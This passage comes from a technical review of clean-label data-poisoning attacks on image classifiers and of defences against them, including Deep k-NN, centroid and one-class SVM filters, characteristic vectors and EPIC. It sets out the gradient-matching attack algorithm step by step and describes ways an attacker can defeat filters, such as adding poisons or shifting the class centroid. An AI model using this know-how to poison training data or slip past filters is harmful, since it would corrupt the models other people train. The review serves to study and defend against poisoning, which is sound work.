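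The defence can fail when the target's class is much smaller than the others. Peri and colleagues reduced the number of frogs while keeping 50 images in every other class and k at 100. The defence began to fail when fewer than about 35 frogs were left. Five poisons could not outvote that many frogs by themselves, so clean ships probably supplied the other votes. A neighbourhood of 100 images can hold all 35 frogs and 65 other images. When the defence checks one poison, those 65 can include the other four poisons and up to 45 clean ships, which gives "ship" up to 49 votes. With all 50 frogs in the neighbourhood, "frog" would win by at least one vote.

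To fix this, they copy the images of each small class until it is as large as the biggest class. Ten frog images become 50 when each appears five times, so each one near a poison counts as five votes. With this step, the defence worked almost perfectly at every class size they tried. The copying also raised test accuracy by 8% when frog images were very scarce, because the model trained on them more often.

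The experiments with copying were run only with a small target class. If the base class is the small one, copying it also copies the poisons, and r copies of n poisons form a cluster of rn. The test can still delete them with k equal to the size of the largest class if poisons make up less than about half of the original small class. For example, it could delete the poisons if they were five of the 15 ships, but not if they were ten.

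### Bullseye Polytope against the vote

Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against their own attack, again using 500 training images, with ships as the poisons and frogs as the targets. The attacker did not anticipate the defence, and the victim trained only the last layer. The figures are averages over 50 targets and eight networks. Unlike Peri and colleagues, they included poisons that had failed to fool the undefended model.

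| k | Of 5 poisons, deleted | All images deleted | Attack success | Of 10 poisons, deleted | All images deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test | – | – | 42.5% | – | – | 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.18 | 36.5 | 20.5% | 4.30 | 38.8 | 49.25% |
| 2 | 2.42 | 21.9 | 24.75% | 2.71 | 22.8 | 51.75% |
| 3 | 3.81 | 27.9 | 11.75% | 4.92 | 30.4 | 38.75% |
| 8 | 4.77 | 25.7 | 1.25% | 5.68 | 27.2 | 31.25% |
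| 10 | 4.97 | 26.4 | 0% | 6.53 | 28.3 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 4.98 | 26.4 | 0% | 9.50 | 30.6 | 3% |
| 22 | 4.98 | 26.6 | 0% | 9.91 | 31.2 | 0.25% |

The results follow the counting rule closely. For five poisons, the rule requires k = 9, and the test deletes nearly all of them at k = 10 but misses some at k = 8. For ten poisons, the rule requires k = 19, and the test misses a few at k = 18 but deletes almost all of those at k = 22. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried 25 poisons, which made up half the ship class, and recall again reached 100% when k was about twice the number of poisons.

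The drop between k = 1 and k = 2 comes from the tie rule. At k = 1, the test deletes a poison whose nearest neighbour is a frog. At k = 2, it keeps the same poison if the second neighbour is a ship, because the two labels tie with one vote each. The test also deletes fewer clean images for this reason. A smaller drop occurs from k = 3 to k = 4. A defender who wants to catch poisons with a small k should therefore choose an odd number.

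The test gives only partial protection when it misses some of the poisons. At k = 10, it deletes six or seven of the ten poisons on average, leaving three or four, and the attack still succeeds 26.5% of the time. That is close to the 28% that Aghakhani and colleagues measured with only three poisons and no defence.

Convex polytope was easier to stop. At k = 1, the test cut its success from 37.25% to 6.75% with five poisons, compared with a drop from 42.5% to 20.5% for Bullseye Polytope. Convex polytope's poisons cluster less, so fewer of them protect each other from deletion. With ten poisons, though, the number of convex polytope poisons deleted levelled off at 9.61, while the attack's success fell to zero. The leftover poisons may be ones the attack weighted so lightly that they stayed among the ships in feature space, where a vote cannot find them but they do little harm.

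The number of clean images deleted barely depends on the attack. Subtracting the poisons from the totals leaves about 21 clean images at k = 10 with five poisons, 22 at k = 10 with ten, and 21 at k = 22 with ten. Peri and colleagues' figure of 4.3% implies about the same number for the same kind of dataset. This consistency supports the explanation that most false alarms are ordinary images that φ places badly. The test would presumably delete about 21 images from a dataset with no poisons, so deletions are not evidence of an attack.

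Precision depends mostly on how many poisons there are to find. It is 19% with five poisons and 32% with ten, although the test works equally well in both cases. The defender loses about 4% of the clean images either way.

### When the poisons win the vote

Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the test when they outnumbered the training images of the target's class. Suppose 25 poisoned ships surround a frog, and the training set contains only 20 frogs. Each poison has 24 other poisons nearby, and "frog" can never get more than 20 votes, whatever the value of k. A much larger k might let a third class overtake the ships, but the test would then also delete a lot of clean data. Copying the 20 frogs until there are 50 should restore the correct result, since there could then be up to 50 frog votes against each poison.

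Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can help more poisons survive the vote by deliberately placing extra ones close to them. Each extra poison raises the k that the defender needs by two. Adding poisons takes almost no extra computing time, since Bullseye Polytope makes ten about as quickly as five, but the attacker has to get more doctored images into the dataset.

The test also does badly when the target belongs to none of the victim's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried ten flower photographs with "ship" as the attacker's chosen label. The attack succeeded 66% of the time at k = 50, although the same k completely stopped attacks on frogs. Only values of k above 150 stopped it completely, and the test then deleted more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

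Those totals imply about 25 poisons, so each poison starts with up to 24 votes for "ship" from the others, and another class needs at least 25 votes to beat it. When the target is a frog, the clean images nearest to the poisons are mostly frogs, so k = 49 is enough. When the target is a flower, the clean neighbours come from several classes and split the vote. If they were divided evenly between five classes, k would have to be at least 145, which is close to the measured value. The real neighbours were surely less evenly divided, and any clean ships among them would raise the required k further.

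A larger k can fix the split vote, though with a drawback, but it can't fix a collision that stopped partway. In the last variant of the two-dimensional example, which had only two clean airplanes, the attack worked even though the poisons reached only (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). The three nearest neighbours of each poison are the other poison and the two clean frogs, so "frog" is the majority label for every possible k, and the test keeps both poisons.

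Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may work less well when the poisons don't cluster near the target's class. Their trials could hardly have revealed this weakness, because they included only attacks that had succeeded with large changes to the pixels. Han and colleagues, who limited those changes and set k to the class size, found fewer than half of the poisons in every CIFAR-10 test, even though k was several times larger than the counting rule requires.

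## Outlier tests within each class

A nearest-neighbour vote depends on which other classes surround a poison, so it does badly when the target is a flower and the victim model has no flower class. Outlier tests within a class avoid this problem by ignoring the other classes. For example, they delete the images labelled "frog" whose feature vectors lie far from those of the other frog images. A frog image altered to have features like those of an airplane or a flower should be among them.

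### The centroid test

The centroid of a class is the average of its feature vectors. If class y has N images x₁, …, x_N, its centroid is

c_y = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)

The test ranks the images by their distance from the centroid, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c_y‖, and deletes the farthest qN of them, rounded down. The *quota* q is the same for every class. Peri and colleagues adapted the test from older defences that were not specific to neural networks. One of those deletes everything outside a fixed radius, so it can delete nothing from a tightly clustered class, whereas the quota test always deletes the full number, even from a class with no poisons.

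A single ranking of all the images would avoid this, but some classes are naturally more spread out, so most of the deleted images would come from them. Dey and Islam saw this problem with SPECTRE, a different test that also scores images within their own class. When they deleted the 2,728 images with the highest scores overall, 2,372 came from outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisons.

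### The one-class SVM

A one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues described in 2001, draws a boundary around the images of a class and treats whatever falls outside as an outlier. Write zᵢ for the feature vector φ(xᵢ). With the radial kernel that Peri and colleagues used, a point z gets the score

s(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²)

Each image in the class adds to the score, and images closer to z add more. The constant γ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The test deletes an image if its score is below a cut-off ρ.

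Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cut-off. The score can also be written as an inner product ⟨w, ψ(z)⟩, where ψ is the mapping that belongs to the kernel, and the method minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νN) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, ψ(zᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which image i falls short of the cut-off. The defender sets ν, which caps the share of images that can lie outside the boundary. In the solution, the weights sum to one, no weight exceeds 1/(νN), and every image outside the boundary has that maximum weight.

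This makes the method poor at rejecting a tight cluster. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, 50 of them poisons packed closely together, and ν = 0.01, so the maximum weight is 1/50. If all 50 poisons were outside the boundary, they would hold all the weight, and each would score close to 1, the highest possible score. But a score that high would place them inside the boundary, so they cannot all be outside it.

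### Results from 2020

Peri and colleagues ran both tests on the same poisons as Deep k-NN. They set ν to 0.01 for the SVM.

| Test | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99.0% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
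| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Peri and colleagues call it surprising that the centroid test did so much better against convex polytope. The size of the quota does not explain the difference, because it about matched the number of poisons in both trials. The quota was 1% in the collision trial, or about 50 images from a class with 50 poisons. Judging by the clean images lost, it must have been 10% in the polytope trial, or five images from a class with five poisons. In both trials, the test could find every poison only if all of them were farther from the centroid than every clean image in the class.

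The number of clean images is a more likely reason. The collision poisons had to be farther out than nearly all of about 5,000 clean frogs, and if only one frog in 200 is naturally very unusual, those 25 frogs would fill half the quota. The polytope poisons were ranked against only 45 clean ships. The trials also used different networks, so the results do not show that either attack is inherently easier to find this way.

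The SVM did badly in both trials. Its trouble with clusters probably explains part of the collision result. In the polytope trial, it stopped no more attacks than random deletion did, and it removed 7.1% of the clean images. That removal rate is odd, because ν = 0.01 allows at most 1% of the images in a class to lie outside the boundary, which with 50 images per class means none. Many images lie exactly on the boundary in such a case, and rounding errors in the solver may have pushed some of them out. If so, a larger ν might have given a fairer test.

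### What the quota costs

Aghakhani and colleagues tested different quotas against the same Bullseye Polytope poisons they used in their Deep k-NN trials, with five or ten poisoned ship images in a class of 50.

| Quota | Images deleted in all | Of 5 poisons, deleted | Attack success | Of 10 poisons, deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 42.5% | – | 57.75% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.00 | 35% | 1.00 | 55% |
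| 6% | 30 | 3.00 | 17.25% | 3.00 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 4.96 | 0.25% | 5.00 | 37.5% |
| 14% | 70 | 4.99 | 0% | 7.00 | 22.25% |
| 18% | 90 | 5.00 | 0% | 8.99 | 3% |
| 20% | 100 | 5.00 | 0.5% | 9.93 | 0.25% |

Within the ship class, the ranking is almost perfect. A 10% quota deletes five ships, of which 4.96 on average are poisons, and with ten poisons a 20% quota does about as well. The 400 trials (50 targets on eight networks) are slightly weaker evidence than 400 independent trials would be, because the poisons always replaced the same five ships and were therefore always ranked against the same 45 clean ones. If a few of those clean ships had been more unusual, the average could have been lower.

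The defender doesn't know that the poisons are ships, so the test also deletes five images from each of the other nine classes, 45 clean images in all. In general, removing m poisons from one of K equally large classes means deleting at least mK images, of which at least m(K − 1) are clean. Precision therefore can't exceed 1/K, which is 10% here and would be 1% with a hundred classes. Deep k-NN deleted about 21 clean images whether there were five poisons or ten, while the centroid test has to delete 45 for five poisons and 90 for ten.

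The defender also has to guess m. A quota of 10% is right for five poisons, but if there are ten, it leaves five behind and the attack still succeeds 37.5% of the time. That is not much below the 42.5% success rate of five poisons with no defence.

When the quota is too small, the test still reduces convex polytope's success more than the other attack's. With ten poisons and a 10% quota, the test deleted five poisons from each attack, but convex polytope's success fell to 21.5%. Convex polytope weights its poisons unevenly, and those farthest from the ships may well carry most of the weight.

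Losing clean images did not hurt accuracy much in these experiments. In Peri and colleagues' polytope trial, models trained after the centroid test averaged 93.4% on test images, against 91.3% after randomly deleting about the same number of images. The model evidently did not need the images farthest from their centroid. But the victim's feature extractor had already learned these ten classes, and losing those images might reduce accuracy more for a model that still had to learn what an unusual ship looks like.

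Other tests that use a quota per class also delete many clean images. Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE and two other within-class tests had to delete between 20% and 25% of every class to catch 90% of the relabelled images in one FLIP attack. The deleted images included between 8,555 and 11,145 clean ones, out of 50,000 images in total.

### How poisons move the centroid

The defender computes the centroid from all the images labelled "frog", including the poisons, so the poisons pull it toward themselves. The two-dimensional example shows how much damage this can do if a third clean frog at (0, 0) joins the ones at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the two poisons stay at (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1).

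| Images labelled "frog" | Distance from the clean frogs' average, (0, 0) | Distance from the average of all five, (1.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frog at (0, 0) | 0 | 1.2 |
| Clean frogs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) | 2 | 2.33 |
| Both poisons | 3.00 | 1.80 |

The poisons are the images farthest from the clean frogs' average, but two clean frogs are farther than the poisons from the centroid that the defender actually has. With a quota of 40%, the test deletes those two clean frogs and keeps both poisons.

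A short calculation gives the general rule. Let a be the poisons' share of the class and D the distance between the poisons' average and the clean images' average. The centroid lies on the line between the two averages, aD from the clean one and (1 − a)D from the poisoned one. Write V_p and V_c for the mean squared distance of the poisons and the clean images from their own averages. The poisons' mean squared distance from the centroid then exceeds the clean images' by

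(1 − 2a)D² + V_p − V_c

With five poisons among 50 ships, a is 0.1 and the first term is 0.8D². With ten poisons, the first term is 0.6D². In the 2020 collision trial, poisons made up only about 1% of the frogs, so they can hardly have moved the centroid. A shift in the centroid therefore does not explain why the test missed half of them.

With 25 poisons among 50 ships, a is one half and the first term disappears. The centroid is midway between the poisons and the clean ships, so the test can separate them only by how widely each group scatters. If the clean ships scatter more, the test deletes them first.

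Aghakhani and colleagues tried this case. The attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 70% of the time after the test had deleted 40% of every class. That quota removes only 20 ships, so at least five of the 25 poisons had to remain, but five poisons alone should succeed much less often. The result looks more like random deletion. If the test had picked its 20 ships at random, about ten would have been poisons. The other 15 poisons would make up 5% of the remaining 300 images, the same share as 25 of the original 500.

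Aghakhani and colleagues point out this second effect, in which the remaining poisons have more influence on training as clean images are removed. A larger quota can therefore strengthen the attack when the test is poor at identifying poisons. They also note that an attacker could add poisons specifically to move the centroid, which is easiest in the small classes typical of transfer learning.

One remedy is to compute the centroid twice. Dey and Islam drop the 20% of each class that lies farthest from a provisional centroid, then average the rest. In their trial on dogs relabelled as cats, this ranked the poisons somewhat better, but the retrained model was no safer, with an attack success rate of 25.7% compared with 23.0% for the plain centroid. This is only indirect evidence, because they used the centroids to compare classes rather than to find outliers, and they tested a dirty-label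 attack. Trimming also depends on the poisons lying far from the provisional centroid, and in the example above it would discard a clean frog.

### Comparing an image with every class

A defender can make better use of centroids by also comparing each image with those of the other classes. In the example, the clean airplanes have their centroid at (4.5, 0). Each poison is 1.50 from that point and 1.80 from the centroid of its own class, the frogs. Every clean image is closer to its own class's centroid. Deleting every image that is closer to another class's centroid therefore removes both poisons and no clean images, without a quota.

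Several defences build on this idea. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), which deals with a different kind of poisoning, flags an example if it lies within a set distance of another class's average. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, which deals with vehicles that train a model together, subtracts an example's distance to the "malicious" class from its distance to the "benign" class and treats a high result as suspicious.

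*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) applies the rule to features from more than the last layer. Image networks often contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. At each of these layers, the network represents an image as many grids of numbers, called channels. The method records the mean and variance of every channel. For example, a channel with the values 1, 3, 3 and 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The means and variances from all these layers form the image's *characteristic vector*.

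The defender computes the same statistics over all the images with a given label, poisons included, to get a characteristic vector for each class. The distance between an image x and a class y is then

d(x, y) = Σᵢ γᵢ [β · dist(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(y)) + (1 − β) · dist(σᵢ²(x), σᵢ²(y))]

The sum runs over the layers. The vectors μᵢ and σᵢ² hold the means and variances at layer i, γᵢ is the weight of that layer, and β divides the weight between means and variances. The function dist is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way. If the class nearest to an image differs from its label, the method deletes the image. Strictly speaking, this is a label test like Deep k-NN, but it compares an image with class averages instead of individual neighbours.

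De Gaspari and colleagues argue that a successful poison must move toward the target's class at every depth of the network. This is not guaranteed, because a collision attack controls only the last layer of features, and a ship image whose pixels have barely changed must still have features much like a ship's in the first few layers. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured results.

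The trials used the usual set-up of poisoned ships and target frogs, with a frozen φ that the attacker knew. Budgets ranged from 10 to 30. The table shows averages over four networks and includes only attacks that succeeded without a defence.

| Attack | Success after Deep k-NN | Success after characteristic vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 4.2% |
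| Gradient matching | 47.7% | 4.0% |

After filtering with characteristic vectors, test accuracy was within 0.1 points of the 89.6% that the models reached on clean data. In another trial, φ came from CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, and the attacks succeeded between 0% and 4.4% of the time.

These are strong results, but the comparison with Deep k-NN is probably unfair. The attacker could poison 14% of the dataset, which would be 70 images, but the ship class has only 50, and De Gaspari and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If there were 70 poisons, they outnumbered the 50 frogs, so Deep k-NN was bound to perform poorly. Deep k-NN generally worked at smaller poison budgets.

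De Gaspari and colleagues also claim that the poisons their method misses are "failed" ones that would not have fooled the model. In their plots, most of the poisons that overlap with clean ships are indeed failed ones. But some attacks still succeeded after filtering, so either a few of the missed poisons worked or the model misclassified those targets for some other reason. Counts of the poisons and clean images removed would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. It also tests only one pair of classes, and it doesn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the channel statistics close to those of a ship.

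No one seems to have independently tested characteristic vectors yet. The 2026 comparison by Han and colleagues leaves them out, along with the centroid test and the one-class SVM.

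## Gradient matching: poisons that stay within their class

Collision attacks move poisons away from their own class in feature space, a shift that nearest-neighbour and outlier tests are designed to detect. Gradient matching targets the direction in which training moves the network's weights and does not constrain where the poisons lie in feature space. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for attacks on victims who train from scratch.

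### From two nested problems to one angle

The attacker looks for a small change Δᵢ to each of the chosen frog images, such that a network trained on the changed images labels the airplane t a frog. Write ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss, which is large when a network with weights θ gives label y a low probability for image x. The attacker's problem is

minimise ℓ(t, frog; θ*) over the changes Δ, where θ* minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

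Each change must stay within ε, and Δᵢ is zero for images that the attacker does not control. Because one minimisation sits inside the other, the attacker could improve the poisons directly only by tracing the effect of every pixel through the victim's entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, traces these effects through only two training steps, but does so on 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs, or passes through the training data.

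Gradient matching is a shortcut that imitates the dirty-label attack of adding the airplane to the training set as a "frog". In that attack, the victim would compute the adversarial gradient, g = ∇ℓ(t, frog; θ), which is the derivative of the loss on the mislabelled airplane with respect to every weight, and move the weights in the opposite direction. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on poison i with its correct label, "frog". If the gᵢ averaged to g throughout training, the network would learn to classify the airplane as a frog without the airplane ever being in the data.

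The size of a gradient varies enormously during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only its direction. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − ⟨g, Σᵢ gᵢ⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖Σᵢ gᵢ‖)

where the sums run over the poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the adversarial gradient and the poisons' combined gradient. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

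The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose some images from the base class and add random changes within ε.
3. Randomly shift, crop and mirror the poisons, as the victim will during training, and compute B.
4. Change the poisons' pixels by one step that lowers B, and clip the result to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 250 rounds. Do all of this eight times from different random changes, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

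The attack depends heavily on the random crops in step 3. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 16 and 1% of the images poisoned, it succeeded every time if the victim did not crop or mirror the images. When the victim did, the success rate fell to 32.5%, but including the same operations in step 3 raised it to 91.25%. Stopping after 50 rounds cut it to 40%, and matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions cut it to 61.25%. These figures have standard errors of 6 to 12 points, since each comes from ten sets of poisons.

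The attacker computes gradients only for the poisons and the target, so the method also scales to large datasets. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, which has over a million training images, in less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

### What Proposition 1 shows and assumes

Geiping and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives conditions under which the victim's ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss. Write L_adv(θ) for that loss, ℓ(t, frog; θ), and L(θ) for the average loss over the whole poisoned training set. The victim trains by gradient descent, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ∇L(θₖ), with step size αₖ. Let γₖ be the angle between ∇L_adv and ∇L at step k, and let M be a limit on how fast ∇L_adv can change as the weights move. A standard inequality then gives

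L_adv(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L_adv(θₖ) − αₖ‖∇L_adv‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γₖ + αₖ²M‖∇L‖²

The term with the cosine is the attacker's gain from the step, and the last term is the most that the curvature of the loss can take back. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

αₖM < cos γₖ · ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇L‖

(The published statement inverts this ratio, but the proof has it as given here.) If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and the step is small enough, a training step also brings the network closer to labelling the airplane a frog.

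The second part of the proposition is that ‖∇L_adv‖ tends to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onward. This also requires that the steps not shrink too quickly, a condition the proposition omits. If the step size halved every time, the weights could converge before the gradient vanished. Even when the gradient does tend to zero, this shows only that the attacker's loss has levelled off, and the network could still label the target an airplane.

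The proposition assumes this alignment, but the algorithm does not guarantee it. The attacker lowers B for one fixed set of weights, while the proposition needs alignment at nearly all the weights the victim passes through. B also covers only the poisons' gradients, whereas ∇L includes the other 99% of the data, including thousands of clean airplanes whose gradients mostly work against the attacker.

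Geiping and colleagues provided better evidence by measuring the average cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradients of the batches on which a ResNet-18 trained. Early in training, the cosine was positive with or without poisons. Later, it stayed positive on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, so ordinary training was making the "frog" label less likely for the target.

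### Why no collision is needed

The network's last layer gives a simple illustration, though it is not part of the proof in *Witches' Brew*. For a layer with the usual softmax output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

(p − y)φ(x)ᵀ

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The gradient is a table with one row per class. If the network is certain that the target is an airplane, labeling the target "frog" makes its frog row −φ(t). If the network gives a poison a frog probability of 0.9, the poison's frog row is −0.1 times its feature vector. The poisons' combined gradient in this row is therefore minus a weighted sum of their feature vectors, and the attacker wants that sum to point roughly along φ(t).

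Suppose φ(t) = (1, 1, 1) and there are two poisons with equal weights, at (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). Each is about 2.4 from the target and has a cosine of 0.58 with it. Their sum, (3, 3, 0), has a cosine of 0.82 with the target, although neither the poisons nor their average is close to it. Training on both poisons raises the target's frog score. With hundreds of poisons, each can contribute a small part of the required direction.

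Adding a third poison at (0, 0, 3) raises the cosine to 1, and the average of the three poisons is then exactly the target, as in Bullseye Polytope. The two results are linked because the last layer also has a bias for each class, whose gradient is p − y. The poisons can therefore match the direction of the weights' and biases' gradients exactly only if some weighted average of their feature vectors equals φ(t). This is the convex polytope condition. Gradient matching can work without meeting this condition because a partial match is enough, and because B also includes the gradients of all the earlier layers, which depend on much more than φ(x).

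If the victim freezes φ, the earlier layers no longer matter, and the attack should behave much more like a collision. De Gaspari and colleagues found something like this in their transfer-learning trials, where the characteristic vectors of gradient-matching poisons from successful attacks overlapped almost exactly with those of clean images from the target's class. The idea that these poisons stay within their own class therefore applies to training from scratch, but not to every use of the attack.

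### Success rates from scratch

To compare objectives fairly, Geiping and colleagues kept their algorithm and replaced only its objective, B, with the feature collision or Bullseye Polytope objective. For each of ten targets, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained eight new networks on the poisoned set.

| Victim's network | ε | Gradient matching | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
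| ResNet-18 | 16 | 90% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Six-layer network | 32 | 86.25% | 78.75% | 52.5% |

MetaPoison, run with its own full procedure, succeeded 42.5% of the time against the ResNet-18. The collision objectives did much better against the six-layer network, but the attacker also had twice the pixel budget there, so the network's depth may not fully explain the improvement.

The attack's success also depends on the victim network's architecture. Geiping and colleagues tested this on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with ε = 8. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 victims, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and only 8% against VGG11. When they made the poisons using six networks, two of each architecture, success against VGG11 rose to 35% and the other two rates rose slightly.

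On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images at ε = 8 gave 80% success against a ResNet-18. To imitate a victim who collects only some of the poisoned data, Geiping and colleagues deleted ImageNet training images at random, poisons included. The attack still worked in all five runs after they deleted half of the images, and in three of five after they deleted 70%. Random deletion leaves the poisons' share of the data unchanged, so a filter that is no better than chance may offer little protection against this attack.

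Later measurements show how much success depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, targeted 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, with one attack for each of the nine wrong labels. They poisoned 1% of the training set and trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. Success averaged 78.94% but varied widely. About 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

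Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets were difficult. They trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each image by how often it received the correct label during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. Poisoning may not explain all of that gap, because a clean network may already give a low-scoring airplane the attacker's label. The researchers excluded such cases from a later analysis, removing 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label.

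Easy targets also need few poisons. In a test on dog images, Xu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the data, or 50 images. The attack succeeded 66% of the time on low-scoring dogs and 26% on high-scoring ones. A filter that removed 450 of 500 poisons might therefore fail to protect an easy target, although the remaining 50 may be less effective than 50 made to work together.

### The filtering test

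Geiping and colleagues also tested whether an outlier filter could find their poisons. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) with ε = 16 and averaged the results over six runs.

| Images removed | Poisons removed by the filter | Poisons removed by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

The counts imply that the filter worked within the base class, although the paper does not state this. Deleting 500 images at random would remove 200 poisons only if 40% of the images were poisons, which is the share that 2,000 poisons make up in a class of 5,000. The filter probably ranked images by their distance from the class centroid, since an accompanying plot shows those distances, which are much the same for poisons and clean images.

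The filter did slightly better than chance, but its recall was only 12% after 500 deletions and 23% after 1,000. Geiping and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering fails against gradient matching.

However, the test was unusually hard for a centroid filter. With 40% of the class poisoned, the term (1 − 2a)D² in the centroid formula is only 0.2D², so the filter might have performed poorly against collision poisons too. A trial at the 1% budget of the main experiments, where the term would be 0.8D², would have been more informative.

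A second plot avoids this problem by showing each image's distance from the target's feature vector, which does not depend on the centroid. It shows that the poisons had not collided with the target. But both plots use features from the victim's network, which had already trained on the poisons labeled as frogs. A φ trained on other data might place the same images differently.

The result may also depend on when during training the defender inspects the features. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, plotted the features of gradient-matching poisons at several points during training from scratch. The poisons that mattered most for the attack were sometimes in their own class, sometimes in the target's class and sometimes on the border.

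### EPIC and isolated gradients

EPIC, a defence by Yang and colleagues, repeatedly searches for poisons while the victim model trains, using gradients instead of features. It does not try to find every poison. The researchers tested different combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed and without which it failed. They call the poisons in this subset *effective*. When the model was trained from scratch, only 8% of the gradient-matching poisons (about 40 images) were effective. In transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope, about 90% were. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the true minimum could be smaller.

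Their explanation is that the pixel budget lets only a few base images match the adversarial gradient closely enough to be effective. As training proceeds, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their class and toward the target's. Each poison starts from a different image and its gradient follows a different path, so its gradient resembles neither the clean frogs' nor the other effective poisons'. The gradients of the ineffective poisons move little and stay in large groups within the class.

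In a high-dimensional space, gradients can all loosely match the same target and still be far from one another. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.3 with the adversarial gradient, and their remaining components are orthogonal to one another. Any two poisons then have a cosine of only 0.09, but the sum of all 40 has a cosine of 0.89 with the adversarial gradient. If each poison instead had a cosine of 0.9 with the adversarial gradient, any two would have a cosine of at least 0.62, and the poisons would form a cluster. Isolation is therefore a plausible sign of gradient matching, but it would be a weaker sign if each poison matched more closely.

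EPIC works as follows:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, compute a gradient for every image and choose a fixed number of *medoids*. These are images chosen so that the total distance from every image to its nearest medoid is as small as possible. (A fast approximate method makes the choice.)
3. Assign every image to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Permanently delete each medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.
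5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

For example, suppose the five images in a class had gradients that were single numbers, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, and EPIC chose two medoids. One would be in the group near zero and the other would be the image at 5, which EPIC would delete because it is alone. If there were another image at 5.1, the two would form a group and both would stay.

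The number of medoids controls how much EPIC deletes. Yang and colleagues set it to 10%, 20% or 30% of the training set. With more medoids, more clean images end up alone in their clusters. If every image were a medoid, EPIC would delete the whole class.

In step 2, EPIC uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, because gradients of the whole network would take too long to compute and compare. For a softmax output, this gradient is Wᵀ(p − y), where W holds the last layer's weights, p is the predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. W is the same for every image and y is the same for every image in a class, so two frog images with the same predicted probabilities have the same gradient, even if their features differ. In effect, EPIC deletes images whose predicted probabilities are unusual for their class.

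Yang and colleagues justify the shortcut with an earlier finding that this gradient captures most of the variation in the size of the full one. But their account of separate paths concerns a space with many dimensions, and ten probabilities can vary in only nine, so the support for EPIC is mainly experimental. They also checked that EPIC does more than remove images the network is unsure about. Deleting the images with the lowest confidence or the highest loss removed more clean images and missed more of the effective poisons than EPIC did.

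### EPIC's original results

For the main trials, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs, using 100 sets of 500 gradient-matching poisons (ε = 8) published by Geiping and colleagues. They also made 20 stronger sets with ε = 16 and trained on those for 40 epochs.

| Medoids | Attack success, ε = 8 | Test accuracy | Attack success, ε = 16 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
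| no EPIC | 45% | 94.95% | 90% | 92.01% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.50% | 10% | 91.15% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% | 0% | 89.07% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% | not reported | not reported |

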